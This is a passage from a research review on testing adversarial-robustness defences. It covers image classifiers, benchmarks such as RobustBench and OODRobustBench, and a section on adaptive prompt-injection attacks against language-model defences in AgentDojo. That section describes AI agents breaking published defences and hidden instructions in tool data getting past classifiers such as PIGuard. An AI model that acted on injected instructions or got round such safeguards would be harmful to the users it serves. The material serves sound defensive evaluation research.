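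In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested a defence that combines a network's internal features at several noisy image resolutions. Its developers had found it effective against several state-of-the-art attacks. Adaptive attacks reduced its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

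An earlier version of this retest had a bug that let the attack make changes ten times larger than the defence allowed. Zhang and colleagues corrected it, and the defence still failed. The bug shows that retests need checking too, which is easy in this case because anyone can measure how far an altered image is from the original.

AI agents can now break some published defences, so the 2020 argument by Tramèr and colleagues that people would always have to design adaptive attacks by hand looks too strong. Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave agents the paper and code for a defence and asked them to produce adversarial examples. In the later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a group of agents working with 2025 models broke 37% of defences in their original research code, and 87% of defences that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. The best single model on the original code, Claude Opus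 4, broke 30%, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If this trend continues, adaptive retests should take much less human work.

### Defences for language models

Retests of text defences have given similar results. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

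*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports both static and adaptive tests of seven existing prompt-injection defences. He, Wang and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs in which a language model handles email, banking and similar tasks using software tools. An attack succeeds if the model carries out the hidden instructions. The static test had 420 cases and five fixed attacks. Because adaptive attacks are expensive, the researchers ran six of them on a subset of 40 cases.

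These are some of the attack success rates for one model, Qwen3-4B. PromptGuard and PIGuard are safety classifiers that screen the retrieved text. MELON compares the model's behaviour with its behaviour in a second, hidden run, and MetaSecAlign is a training method.

| Defence | Static, average | Adaptive, average | Static, worst attack | Adaptive, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 46.2% | 57.5% |
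| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 4.5% | 25.0% |

The static and adaptive columns don't cover the same cases. The researchers chose the 40 cases in the adaptive column because the undefended model had already failed on them under at least one simple attack. We would expect attacks to succeed more often on these cases even without a better attacker, so part of the rise in each row may come from this selection.

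Comparing each defence with the undefended model on the *same* cases avoids the problem. In the static test, PIGuard cut the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 3.3%. On the 40 cases, adaptive attackers succeeded 33.8% of the time with PIGuard and 32.1% without it, so the classifier gave no measurable protection. MetaSecAlign cut the rate from 32.1% to 12.5%. The static averages of PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign are within a percentage point of each other, so the static test does not reveal this difference.

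PIGuard again did no better than no defence on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B (18.8% with PIGuard, 14.2% without). Both tests had too few cases to show that the classifier makes matters worse.

Adaptive attacks on RETA, the researchers' own defence, had an average success rate of 2.9% on Qwen3-4B, the lowest rate for any defence tested. The researchers used the same six attacks on RETA as on the other defences, which is a much harder test than most defences have faced. But the 2.9% figure comes from RETA's developers, just as the original figures for the image defences above came from their developers.

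### What a record of broken defences leaves open

Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they tested, but this does not show that every defence of this kind fails. They did not choose the defences at random. They took papers accepted at three leading conferences that illustrated distinct ideas, and left out defences they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. They reported every defence they selected, so they were not hiding failed attacks. But even if the thirteen had been a random sample, the zero-success formula would show only with 95% confidence that fewer than about 21% of such defences hold up.

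Availability also affects which defences are retested. Croce and Hein asked developers for their models, and several did not reply or could not supply one. Carlini, Rando and colleagues started with 1,652 papers that might describe image defences and narrowed them to 211 distinct ones with public code. Most of that code still would not run after a few hours' work, often because it needed outdated software, which left working defences from 46 papers. Nobody knows whether the other defences are better or worse.

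"Broken" also covers a wide range of outcomes. The defence that fell from 55% to 37% still resists many attacks. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that the original evaluations were inadequate, and did not try to push every defence to 0%. They say that most of the thirteen defences don't add even partial robustness, but that some of the underlying ideas could still help.

The retests of the image defences assumed an attacker who knows everything about the classifier. This is fair, because the developers had claimed robustness against such an attacker, and the retests kept to the same limits on changing the image. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large amounts of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence can be beaten, not how hard it is to beat. A defence that fails their test might still stop a casual attacker or make attacks harder.

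The figures from Nasr and colleagues also can't be used to rank the defences. The team followed each defence's original test procedure where they could and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against it, so they warn that the resulting numbers are not necessarily comparable. If one defence fell to 95% of attacks and another to 98%, we could not conclude that the first is more robust.

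### The defence that has mostly held up

Adversarial training is an important exception that defenders of empirical testing can cite. The developer attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner included the version by Madry and colleagues among the nine defences they tested in 2018. They found no obfuscated gradients, and their attacks left it with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which did not contradict the developers' claims. Two years later AutoAttack lowered the figure to 44.04%, so attacks strong enough to expose dozens of other defences had reduced this one's accuracy by about three points.

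Its successors have been similarly stable. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to assemble stronger combinations of attacks and ran them on 45 leading defences from RobustBench, the public ranking. The attacks lowered the best previous scores for 29 of the defences, but for the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 classifiers at the 8/255 limit, the new scores were only 0.01 to 0.09 points below AutoAttack's.

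This second result is weaker evidence than it seems. The program chose from a pool of eleven attacks that included versions of three of AutoAttack's four, so the two suites probably miss many of the same weaknesses. The longer record is more convincing because many independent researchers have had the opportunity and a strong incentive to break adversarial training.

A defence described as adversarial training can still fail under a stronger attack. Bilateral adversarial training and adversarial interpolation training both attack the network during training, and both lost around 30 points of accuracy or more under AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues also found that adding another defence can make adversarial training worse. One combined defence kept 32% accuracy under their attack, while adversarial training alone keeps more than 40% on the same type of network. They suspect that the attack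 used during training was too weak to find the images the network needed to learn from.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training as empirically robust, but lists several drawbacks. The method scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The network by Madry and colleagues classifies 87% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network of similar design. The robustness gained from adversarial training also does not carry over to other threat models, so a network trained against small changes to every pixel may have little protection against other kinds of changes.

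## Image classifiers tested on kinds of attack they were not trained for

If a developer limits changes to each pixel value to at most 8/255 during adversarial training, the network is trained only on changes of that kind. A foggy or slightly warped photograph usually lies far outside this limit, even though a person would still recognise what it shows. Testers can measure how well the protection carries over by using different kinds of attack on the same photographs.

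### Why protection against one kind of change may not carry over

Researchers limit changes to pixel values in three main ways. The usual 8/255 test uses an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which caps the change to each value. The certificates discussed earlier use an $\ell_2$ limit, which caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. An $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of the absolute changes.

Each limit allows images that the others forbid. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each on a scale of 255 steps. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255, an attacker can move every number by four steps, or 12,288 steps in total. An $\ell_1$ limit of 2000/255 allows only 2,000 steps in total, but the attacker can use them to move seven numbers across almost the whole scale. Warping fits neither limit well, because moving the edge of a black stripe by one pixel may change each number along it by 255 steps,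 although the picture looks the same.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for one simple task no classifier can resist both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. In this task, the right answer is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input contains one strong clue, which is also +1 or −1 and usually matches the answer, and many weak clues. Each weak clue is random noise shifted slightly towards the answer.

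Suppose the strong clue is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak clues, each with a mean of 0.02 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1. One classifier uses only the strong clue and is 95% accurate. Another adds up the weak clues. Their sum has a mean of 200 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 100, so this classifier is right about 98% of the time.

- An attacker who may change every number by 0.04 cannot reverse the strong clue. But he can shift the mean of every weak clue from 0.02 to −0.02, which makes the weak-clue classifier wrong about 98% of the time.
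- An attacker whose changes may add up to 2 can turn the strong clue from +1 into −1, which makes the strong-clue classifier wrong every time. The same budget moves the sum of the weak clues by only 2, which hardly matters.

Combining the clues does not help. When one attack reverses the strong clue in inputs whose right answer is +1, and the other shifts the weak clues upwards in inputs whose right answer is −1, the strong clue usually points to −1 in both groups and the weak clues lean towards +1. The two groups have exactly the same distribution but opposite right answers, so a classifier that does well on one must do badly on the other. Any classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than always answering +1.

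Tramèr and Boneh found a milder trade-off on CIFAR-10, whose real images are much more complicated. A network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes had 71.0% accuracy against them, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose an $\ell_\infty$ or an $\ell_1$ change for each image. Training on both kinds raised the latter figure to 61.1%. Without a trade-off, it could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy against $\ell_1$ attacks of a network trained only on those.

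An attacker can also combine different kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh trained another network against both $\ell_\infty$ changes and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind of change for each image, but dropped to 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

### The Unforeseen Attack Robustness score

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used 100 ImageNet classes to train networks against five kinds of change and test them on 32 combinations of kind and size. Their follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), extended the list to eight kinds: the three pixel limits, warping ("elastic"), fog, snow, a striped noise called Gabor noise, and changes to the values JPEG uses to store an image.

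Attack sizes are hard to compare across kinds of attack, because a fog setting of 128 is unrelated to a pixel change of 128. Kang and colleagues therefore calibrated each attack's range of sizes by its effect. They chose the smallest size so that a network trained against the attack would do about as well as an ordinary network does on unattacked images. They chose the largest size to greatly reduce accuracy even after such training, or to make the images confusing to people. To show why calibration matters, they also tried mismatched ranges, which made the $\ell_1$ and elastic attacks look stronger than they were.

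The score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness or UAR, compares a classifier $f$ with networks that had the advantage of training on the attack. For an attack $A$ at six calibrated sizes $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$,

$$\text{UAR}(A,f)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,f)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)},$$

where Acc is the accuracy of $f$ under attack and ATA is the accuracy of a reference network trained against $A$. As OpenAI (2019), in its announcement of the method, explains, a score near 100 means that the classifier does about as well as a defence with prior knowledge of the attack.

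For the elastic attack, the six reference accuracies are 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5%, which add up to 402.3. An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has a UAR of 24.9, so its six accuracies must add up to about 100. Their average is about 17%, compared with 67% for the references.

Training against $\ell_2$ changes gave fairly broad protection. It raised the average UAR over six other kinds of attack from 14.0 to 50.7, with large gains against every kind except fog. Training against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ changes together took twice the computing power and raised the average only to 50.9.

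### When more training makes things worse

Stronger training against one attack can reduce robustness to another. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* includes these UAR scores for networks trained against increasingly large changes:

| Trained against | Training size | UAR on that attack | UAR on $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | 2 | 68 | 37 |
| Elastic | 4 | 81 | 36 |
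| Elastic | 8 | 91 | 31 |
| $\ell_1$ | 76,500 | 70 | 50 |
| $\ell_1$ | 153,000 | 81 | 54 |
| $\ell_1$ | 306,000 | 87 | 59 |

More training against elastic attacks made classifiers more robust to warping but less robust to $\ell_\infty$ changes, while more $\ell_1$ training improved robustness to both. A rising score on the attack used in training therefore does not show whether robustness to other attacks is improving or getting worse.

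Networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes had a similar problem. Raising the training limit as far as 4 steps per number increased both the UAR on $\ell_\infty$ attacks and the average UAR over the six kinds of attack other than $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. From 8 steps upwards, the $\ell_\infty$ score kept rising but the average fell. A developer who tested only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have seen only improvement. Kang and colleagues suggest that heavy training fits the network to one kind of distortion at the expense of the rest.

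### ImageNet-UA

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built a larger benchmark, ImageNet-UA, in a much revised version of the same paper that covers models from as late as 2023. It has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Eight form the core test, and developers may use the other eleven to tune their defences.

Each attack adds an effect with adjustable settings. The "wood" attack draws rings like wood grain over the photograph, and "snow" adds flakes whose brightness the attacker can adjust individually. The attacker follows the gradient, as in a pixel attack, but changes these settings instead of the pixels. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 55.2% of images correctly when the settings were random and 1.6% after the attacker had optimised them.

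The benchmark's score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight core attacks at medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues checked that people could still recognise the images. Raters correctly identified 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. They did worst on "glitch", which greys out the picture and shifts the colours in horizontal bars. They identified only 80.2% of those images, so some of the classifiers' errors on them may be excusable.

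Developers may not train on the core attacks. These are some of the results on ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against $\ell_2$ changes | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer design, no adversarial training | 0.0% | 19.2% |
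| ViT-base, a transformer, trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2, pretrained on a very large image collection without labels | 15.3% | 27.7% |

The two adversarially trained ResNets rank in the opposite order in the two columns. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no measured robustness to the $\ell_\infty$ attack, yet it scores higher than both of them on UA2. Among adversarially trained networks in general, the two measures are correlated, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that rankings mostly stayed the same under new attacks.

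DINOv2's first place is doubtful. When Kaufmann and colleagues used two attacks from AutoAttack instead of their standard gradient attack, DINOv2's $\ell_\infty$ accuracy dropped from 15.3% to 0.0%. The core attacks behind UA2 are of a new kind, but they use the same search method as the standard attack, so they may be just as badly optimised and have missed many of DINOv2's weaknesses.

On CIFAR-10, two training methods did about equally well. One trained networks against a pixel limit on a set of generated images about 1,000 times the size of the original, and scored up to 51.5%. The other, Meta Noise Generation, learns what noise to add to the training images and scored 51.1%. In the same comparison, the best network trained against a single pixel limit scored 39.8%. A third method limits the training attacks by an estimate of how different two images look to a person. On 100 ImageNet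 classes it scored 26.2%, or 29.5% with an added penalty on variation in the network's internal features, while the best network trained against a pixel limit scored 25.0%.

### Averages and worst cases

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. For each attack they calculate a "competitiveness ratio",

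$$\text{CR}(f,A)=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of } f \text{ under } A}{\text{accuracy under } A \text{ of a network trained against } A}.$$

They rank the classifiers by the average of the 180 ratios and again by the minimum. The highest average was 67.76, but the highest minimum was only 3.30, so every classifier did worse than random guessing under at least one attack. The three classifiers with the highest minimums came fourth, fifth and sixth by average.

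A small example shows how the two orders can differ. Here are the accuracies of two imaginary classifiers under three attacks:

| | Pixel change | Warping | Fog | Average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80% | 70% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Classifier B | 40% | 35% | 30% | 35% | 30% |

A is better if the three attacks are equally common, and it stays better until fog makes up about 56% of attacks, with the other two still equally common. But an attacker who knows A's weakness will always use fog, and then B is better. Which classifier is more robust therefore depends on whether attackers choose their methods without regard to the classifier or look for its weakness.

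Even the worst-attack figure can overstate robustness. As the AutoAttack results showed, different attacks may succeed on different images, so an attacker who tries all three on each image could fool B every time. Tramèr and Boneh measure accuracy against this stronger attacker, whereas the lowest ratio in MultiRobustBench is based on one attack applied to all images.

In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results, the ranking of two networks reversed when the attacker could choose the type of attack for each image. Averaged over $\ell_\infty$ attacks and rotations with shifts, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes scored 40.0% and one trained against rotations and shifts scored 41.3%. When the attacker could choose, they scored 8.7% and 0.0%. For a test on 1,000 images, the 1.3-point difference in the averages is small, but the 8.7-point difference in the worst case is large.

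An average also depends on which attacks the testers include. The three pixel limits account for 60 of the 180 attacks in MultiRobustBench, so they make up a third of the average. Adding easy attacks can raise the average but never the worst case. The attacks are not a random sample of those a classifier will meet in use, so neither figure estimates its accuracy there.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues found that longer training generally raised the average ratio but reduced the lowest one, because the networks got worse against elastic attacks. A developer who uses the average to decide when to stop training could therefore make a network less robust to the attacks it handles worst.

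### Once the attacks are published

Once a benchmark of unforeseen attacks is public, anyone can train a classifier on those attacks, which defeats the benchmark's purpose. Kaufmann and colleagues forbid this, but a developer can follow the rule and still learn from the benchmark, for example by trying twenty training methods and publishing the one with the best score.

One answer is to record what each developer knew. MultiRobustBench lists the share of its attacks that were used to train each classifier, which was 8.84% for the classifier with the best average. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues also plan to add new attacks as they appear. A classifier completed before an attack was invented cannot have been trained on it, so retesting old classifiers on new attacks remains fair. A classifier that fails on a published attack is vulnerable to it whether or not its developer knew of the attack,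 so failures also remain informative.

In *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) doubt that one fixed model can resist every present and future kind of attack, citing the 3.30 from MultiRobustBench. They propose that developers should also aim for "resilience". A resilient defence keeps its robustness to known attacks and its accuracy on ordinary images, has some robustness to a new attack, and recovers quickly once that attack appears. This is a sensible goal for operators who can detect new attacks and retrain, but it helps less when a single successful attack is enough to do the damage.

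### Results from 2025 and 2026

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, train a network against one attack and briefly retrain it whenever a new one appears. They find that ordinary adversarial training generalises poorly to unseen attacks, and that retraining on a new attack can reduce robustness to old ones.

Their remedy is a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's class scores. They prove that the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the largest score movements each attack can cause, plus a sampling error. During initial training, the penalty can directly reduce only the movement under the known attack, so the theorem doesn't guarantee protection against an unknown one. In experiments with retraining on a sequence of attacks that included $\ell_2$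 changes, warping and recolouring, the penalty raised accuracy against the worst of these for each image by 5.48 percentage points. The study also uses the eight core attacks from ImageNet-UA, partly for retraining, so they are no longer unforeseen for these networks.

Other recent papers use "unseen" more narrowly. *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) tests networks that repair attacked images, but its only unseen attack is DeepFool, a 2015 method that searches for small pixel changes. Success against DeepFool shows that the repair works against another search method, which is much weaker evidence of robustness than success against fog or warping.

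*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports that a detector of attacked images, trained on two attacks, was 93.5 to 97.5% accurate on four others. The attacked images were built to fool a ResNet-18 classifier. An attacker who also had to get past the detector would search for different images, as in the retests of earlier detectors.

Researchers still use MultiRobustBench to compare training methods. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports a better average ratio for its method on one network design and similar averages on others, often with less computation. It compares methods on clean accuracy, average ratio and amount of computation, but a method can have a better average and still have almost no robustness to the worst attack.

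## Whether rankings of image classifiers carry over to new data and new attacks

Someone choosing between two classifiers needs to know which has the higher robust accuracy, not the exact values. A fixed attack suite that misses many adversarial examples can still rank the two correctly, as long as it misses about as many on both.

Suppose a suite measures $m_A$ and $m_B$ for two classifiers, and that it overstates their true robust accuracies by $g_A$ and $g_B$ points. Classifier A is truly more robust if and only if

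$$g_A-g_B<m_A-m_B.$$

If the suite overstates both classifiers' robust accuracy by 10 points, a measured lead of 2 points is real. But if it overstates A's by 10 points and B's by only 1, A is more robust only when its measured lead is more than 9 points. Developers' own published scores ranked classifiers so badly because they overstated robust accuracy by amounts ranging from almost nothing to at least 40 points.

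### One attack suite for every entrant

RobustBench tries to keep the overstatement small and similar for all entrants. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves on every submitted model, with the same limit on changes, and they admit only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The gradient must not be zero for most inputs.
- The same image must always get the same answer, which rules out defences that rely on randomness.
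- The classifier must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because following the gradient through that process is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences outside these limits often just make gradient attacks harder. They accept that the conditions could bias the leaderboard, but prefer a reliable ranking of some models to an unreliable ranking of all. Their software also gives a warning when AutoAttack's result looks unreliable, and anyone may submit a stronger attack. The leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached, and ranks the models by the lower figure.

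In 2026, RobustBench lists 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, the newest from 2024. The leader has 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 65.87% for the leader in late 2020. Robust models are still considerably less accurate than ordinary ones on unattacked images. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the ten most robust models classify 93.65% of these images correctly on average, almost six points less than the best ordinary classifier.

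More than 40 of the 98 models were already on the list in late 2020, and only one of their scores has dropped noticeably since. That model, k-winners-take-all, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% but kept its place relative to the others. An unchanged score may mean only that nobody submitted a stronger attack, but the automated retest by Liu, Peng and Tang also barely changed the leading scores.

The ranking has gone wrong near the top, and in a consistent way. Four entries on the CIFAR-10 list and RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100 consist of an existing robust network with an extra component. These are their robust accuracies:

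| Added component | Original network, AutoAttack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 leader | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, each component seemed to add between 1 and 5 points, but a better attack removed the whole gain. For the MeanSparse networks, the attackers replaced the component's gradient with an approximation, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had done in 2018. For the network with the neural ODE block, they built adversarial images on the original network and transferred them. These images succeeded where AutoAttack's direct attack had failed, which is one of the warning signs from the 2018 study.

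RobustBench's automatic warning appears next to the neural ODE entry but not next to the MeanSparse ones. On AutoAttack's figures alone, MeanSparse would lead both lists, and Bunzel, who uses those figures, calls it the most robust CIFAR-10 model. MeanSparse scored 1.57 points higher than the original network under AutoAttack, but its score overstated its accuracy by at least 2.18 points. Correcting for this puts the original network 0.61 points ahead, but we can't be sure it is better, because the difference is 61 photographs out of 10,000 and both accuracy figures are still upper bounds.

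A single attack suite therefore ranks similar models well. It is least reliable for a new component that nobody has yet designed an attack for, which is often what a developer wants to evaluate.

### New photographs without an attacker

RobustBench attacks the same test photographs every time. Developers have compared models on them for years, so they may have picked methods that happen to suit those photographs. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar tested for this using clean accuracy in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new photographs for the same classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on them. According to Li and colleagues, the resulting test sets are CIFAR-10.1, which has about 2,000 new images from the same source as CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-V2, which has ten new images for each of ImageNet's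 1,000 classes.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images, but the classifiers mostly kept their order, and the better ones extended their lead. This suggests that accuracy fell because the new photographs were slightly harder for every classifier, rather than because years of reuse had tuned the best classifiers to the old photographs. Such tuning should have shrunk their lead.

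These results concern accuracy without an attacker, so they don't show whether an order based on robust accuracy would survive too.

### OODRobustBench

Li and colleagues tested this on a large scale in OODRobustBench. The published version, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, covers 706 robust models. RobustBench's developers had already seen robust accuracy on old and new data rise together, but they had used only 39 models and three changes of data, according to the OODRobustBench website.

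Each model goes through 86 tests, which makes about 60,700 evaluations in total:

- One test uses the original photographs and the kind of attack that the model met in training.
- Another 79 use the same kind of attack on different photographs. Four of these use new collections, such as CIFAR-10.1 or artistic renditions of the same objects. The other 75 use the original photographs with one of 15 defects, such as noise, blur, fog or low contrast, each at five strengths.
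- The last six use the original photographs and new attacks. For models trained at the 8/255 limit, these are a larger limit of 12/255, an $\ell_2$ limit, recolouring, warping, and two attacks called PPGD and LPA, which limit how different the image looks according to an estimate of human perception.

(The total of 23 data shifts counts the four collections for CIFAR-10, four for ImageNet, and the 15 defects.)

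Li and colleagues tested pixel changes with MM5, an attack about 32 times faster than AutoAttack, which would have taken too long for so many tests. On RobustBench's models, accuracy under MM5 differed from accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.16 percentage points on average. The difference can be larger for unusual designs. For example, one combination of two networks had 69.5% accuracy under MM5, while RobustBench lists it at 68.06%.

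As already reported, CIFAR-10 models trained at the 8/255 limit had average losses of 18 points. For CIFAR-10 models trained against $\ell_2$ changes, robust accuracy fell by 20 points on new data and 42 points under new attacks. For ImageNet models, it fell by 27 points on new data and 22 points under new attacks.

### Predicting the new score from the old one

To test whether the ranking holds after a shift, Li and colleagues plot each model's robust accuracy before the shift against its robust accuracy afterward and fit a straight line. The slope shows how much of a difference between two models remains after the shift, on average. The line's $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the new scores that it accounts for, ranging from 0, when the line is useless for prediction, to 1, when every model lies exactly on it.

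The published tables give each model's distance from the line, so we can work out the lines themselves. For CIFAR-10 models trained at the 8/255 limit, with $x$ as the original robust accuracy in percent,

$$\text{new data}\approx 0.71x-5.2,\qquad \text{new attacks}\approx 0.47x+4.8.$$

Take a network trained with a method called adversarial weight perturbation, which scored 60.1% on the original test. The lines predict about 37.5% on new data and 33% under new attacks. It actually scored 38.2% and 31.3%. (This is not an independent test of the prediction if the network was among those used to fit the lines.)

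If one model leads another by 10 points on the original test, we would expect it to lead by about 7 points on new data and a little under 5 points under new attacks. The strongest models therefore lose the most points. Averaged over the two kinds of shift, the top model fell from 70.7% to 40.1%, and the model ranked 111th fell from 43.3% to 25.0%, so each kept 57 or 58% of its original score.

Li and colleagues also extend the lines to a perfect original score, where a model would reach only 66% on new data and 52% under new attacks. This is a long extrapolation, because no model in their CIFAR-10 table scored above 71%, but it suggests that better scores on the standard test won't be enough to make a model robust.

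The averages hide a large difference between kinds of shift, which the 2023 preprint shows in more detail. For natural changes of photographs, the line fits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and a slope of 0.64. For attacks other than bounded pixel changes, the $R^2$ is 0.62 and the slope 0.37. A ten-point lead would then shrink to 6.4 points on the new photographs and 3.7 points under the other attacks. The preprint also gives $R^2$ for each new attack:

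| New attack on models trained at 8/255 | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Same kind of change, up to 12/255 | 0.98 |
| Recolouring | 0.83 |
| $\ell_2$ limit | 0.74 |
| PPGD | 0.29 |
| Warping | 0.10 |
| LPA | 0.02 |

A model's score on the standard test predicts its accuracy under slightly larger pixel changes very well, but it barely predicts accuracy under warping or LPA. The preprint reports an $R^2$ of 0.84 for the average over all six attacks. That figure is high only because the average includes attacks that resemble the original one.

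The preprint and the published version disagree about how to do better than the lines predict. The preprint reports that extra training data and newer network designs helped. The published version reports that most such techniques had little or no benefit, and names only a few training methods as promising. In one of its comparisons, a network trained with extra real photographs scored 0.7 points above the new-data line, and the same design without them scored 0.3 points above it. The extra photographs therefore added only 0.4 points beyond what the higher original score already predicted.

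### Why a good fit may not settle a close comparison

A line through hundreds of models can fit well while many neighbouring pairs change places. We can estimate how often this happens. Suppose that the models' original scores have a standard deviation of $s$ points, and that their distances from the line are independent and follow a normal distribution. If one model leads another by $d$ points on the original test, the chance that it still leads after the shift is

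$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2(1-R^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. With $s=7$, an assumed but plausible value, the chances are as follows.

| Lead on the original test | Natural shifts ($R^2=0.99$) | Attacks of another kind ($R^2=0.62$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 84% | 55% |
| 3 points | 99.9% | 65% |
| 10 points | over 99.9% | 90% |

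For attacks of another kind, a one-point lead is little better than a coin toss at predicting which network will be more robust, and even a ten-point lead is wrong one time in ten. In Li and colleagues' table, a network trained with RST, a method that uses extra unlabelled images, leads one trained with MART by 59.8% to 56.7% on the original test and by 36.7% to 35.5% on new data. Under new attacks, the MART network leads by 32.6% to 31.1%.

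The good fit may also be partly due to the choice of models. Li and colleagues trained 519 of the 706 models themselves, using four training methods and 20 network designs, and these models are usually weaker and less varied in their training than the published ones. They calculated the correlations on the 557 models left after removing the weakest. When they removed more of the weaker models, $R^2$ dropped considerably for several shifts, including noise, fog, low contrast and recolouring. The original ranking is therefore less reliable among the strong and varied models that people most want to compare.

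### Two models that changed places

One network trained with a method called HAT fell from 22nd place on the original test to 57th after the shifts. When the photographs contained Gaussian noise, its robust accuracy dropped by 46 points, compared with 9 for the average model. Yet it was only about 3 points below the line both over all the data shifts and for new attacks. That was enough to lower its rank so far because the models' scores are close together. On the original test, just 4.2 points separated the 22nd model from the 52nd.

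RobustBench has three other networks trained with HAT, and none collapsed under noise, so the training method alone was not enough to predict the failure. Li and colleagues also found similar collapses in every model trained with either of two automated ways of varying the training images, but they don't know the cause.

The 70th-ranked network that beat the leader under new attacks in the earlier comparison was trained with hypersphere embedding. It rose to third place overall. Its rise came entirely from the new attacks, where it was about 16 points above the line, since on new data it did slightly worse than the line predicts. This may be real robustness, or these attacks may work badly on this network, as the standard gradient attack did on DINOv2. Someone would need to adapt the attacks to the network to find out.

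### The objection that AutoAttack is too easy to detect

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the benchmark's changes of 8/255 to images are unrealistically large, because a simple detector can spot them. They also argue that results on small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, do not generalise to larger ones.

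In one study, researchers trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with six methods. A detector then looked for attacked images by measuring how strongly coarse and fine patterns appear in the network's internal features. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector. Without the detector, AutoAttack and an older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network, both succeeded on 100% of images. With the detector, AutoAttack's success rate fell to 0.33% and the Carlini-Wagner attack's fell to 40.67%.

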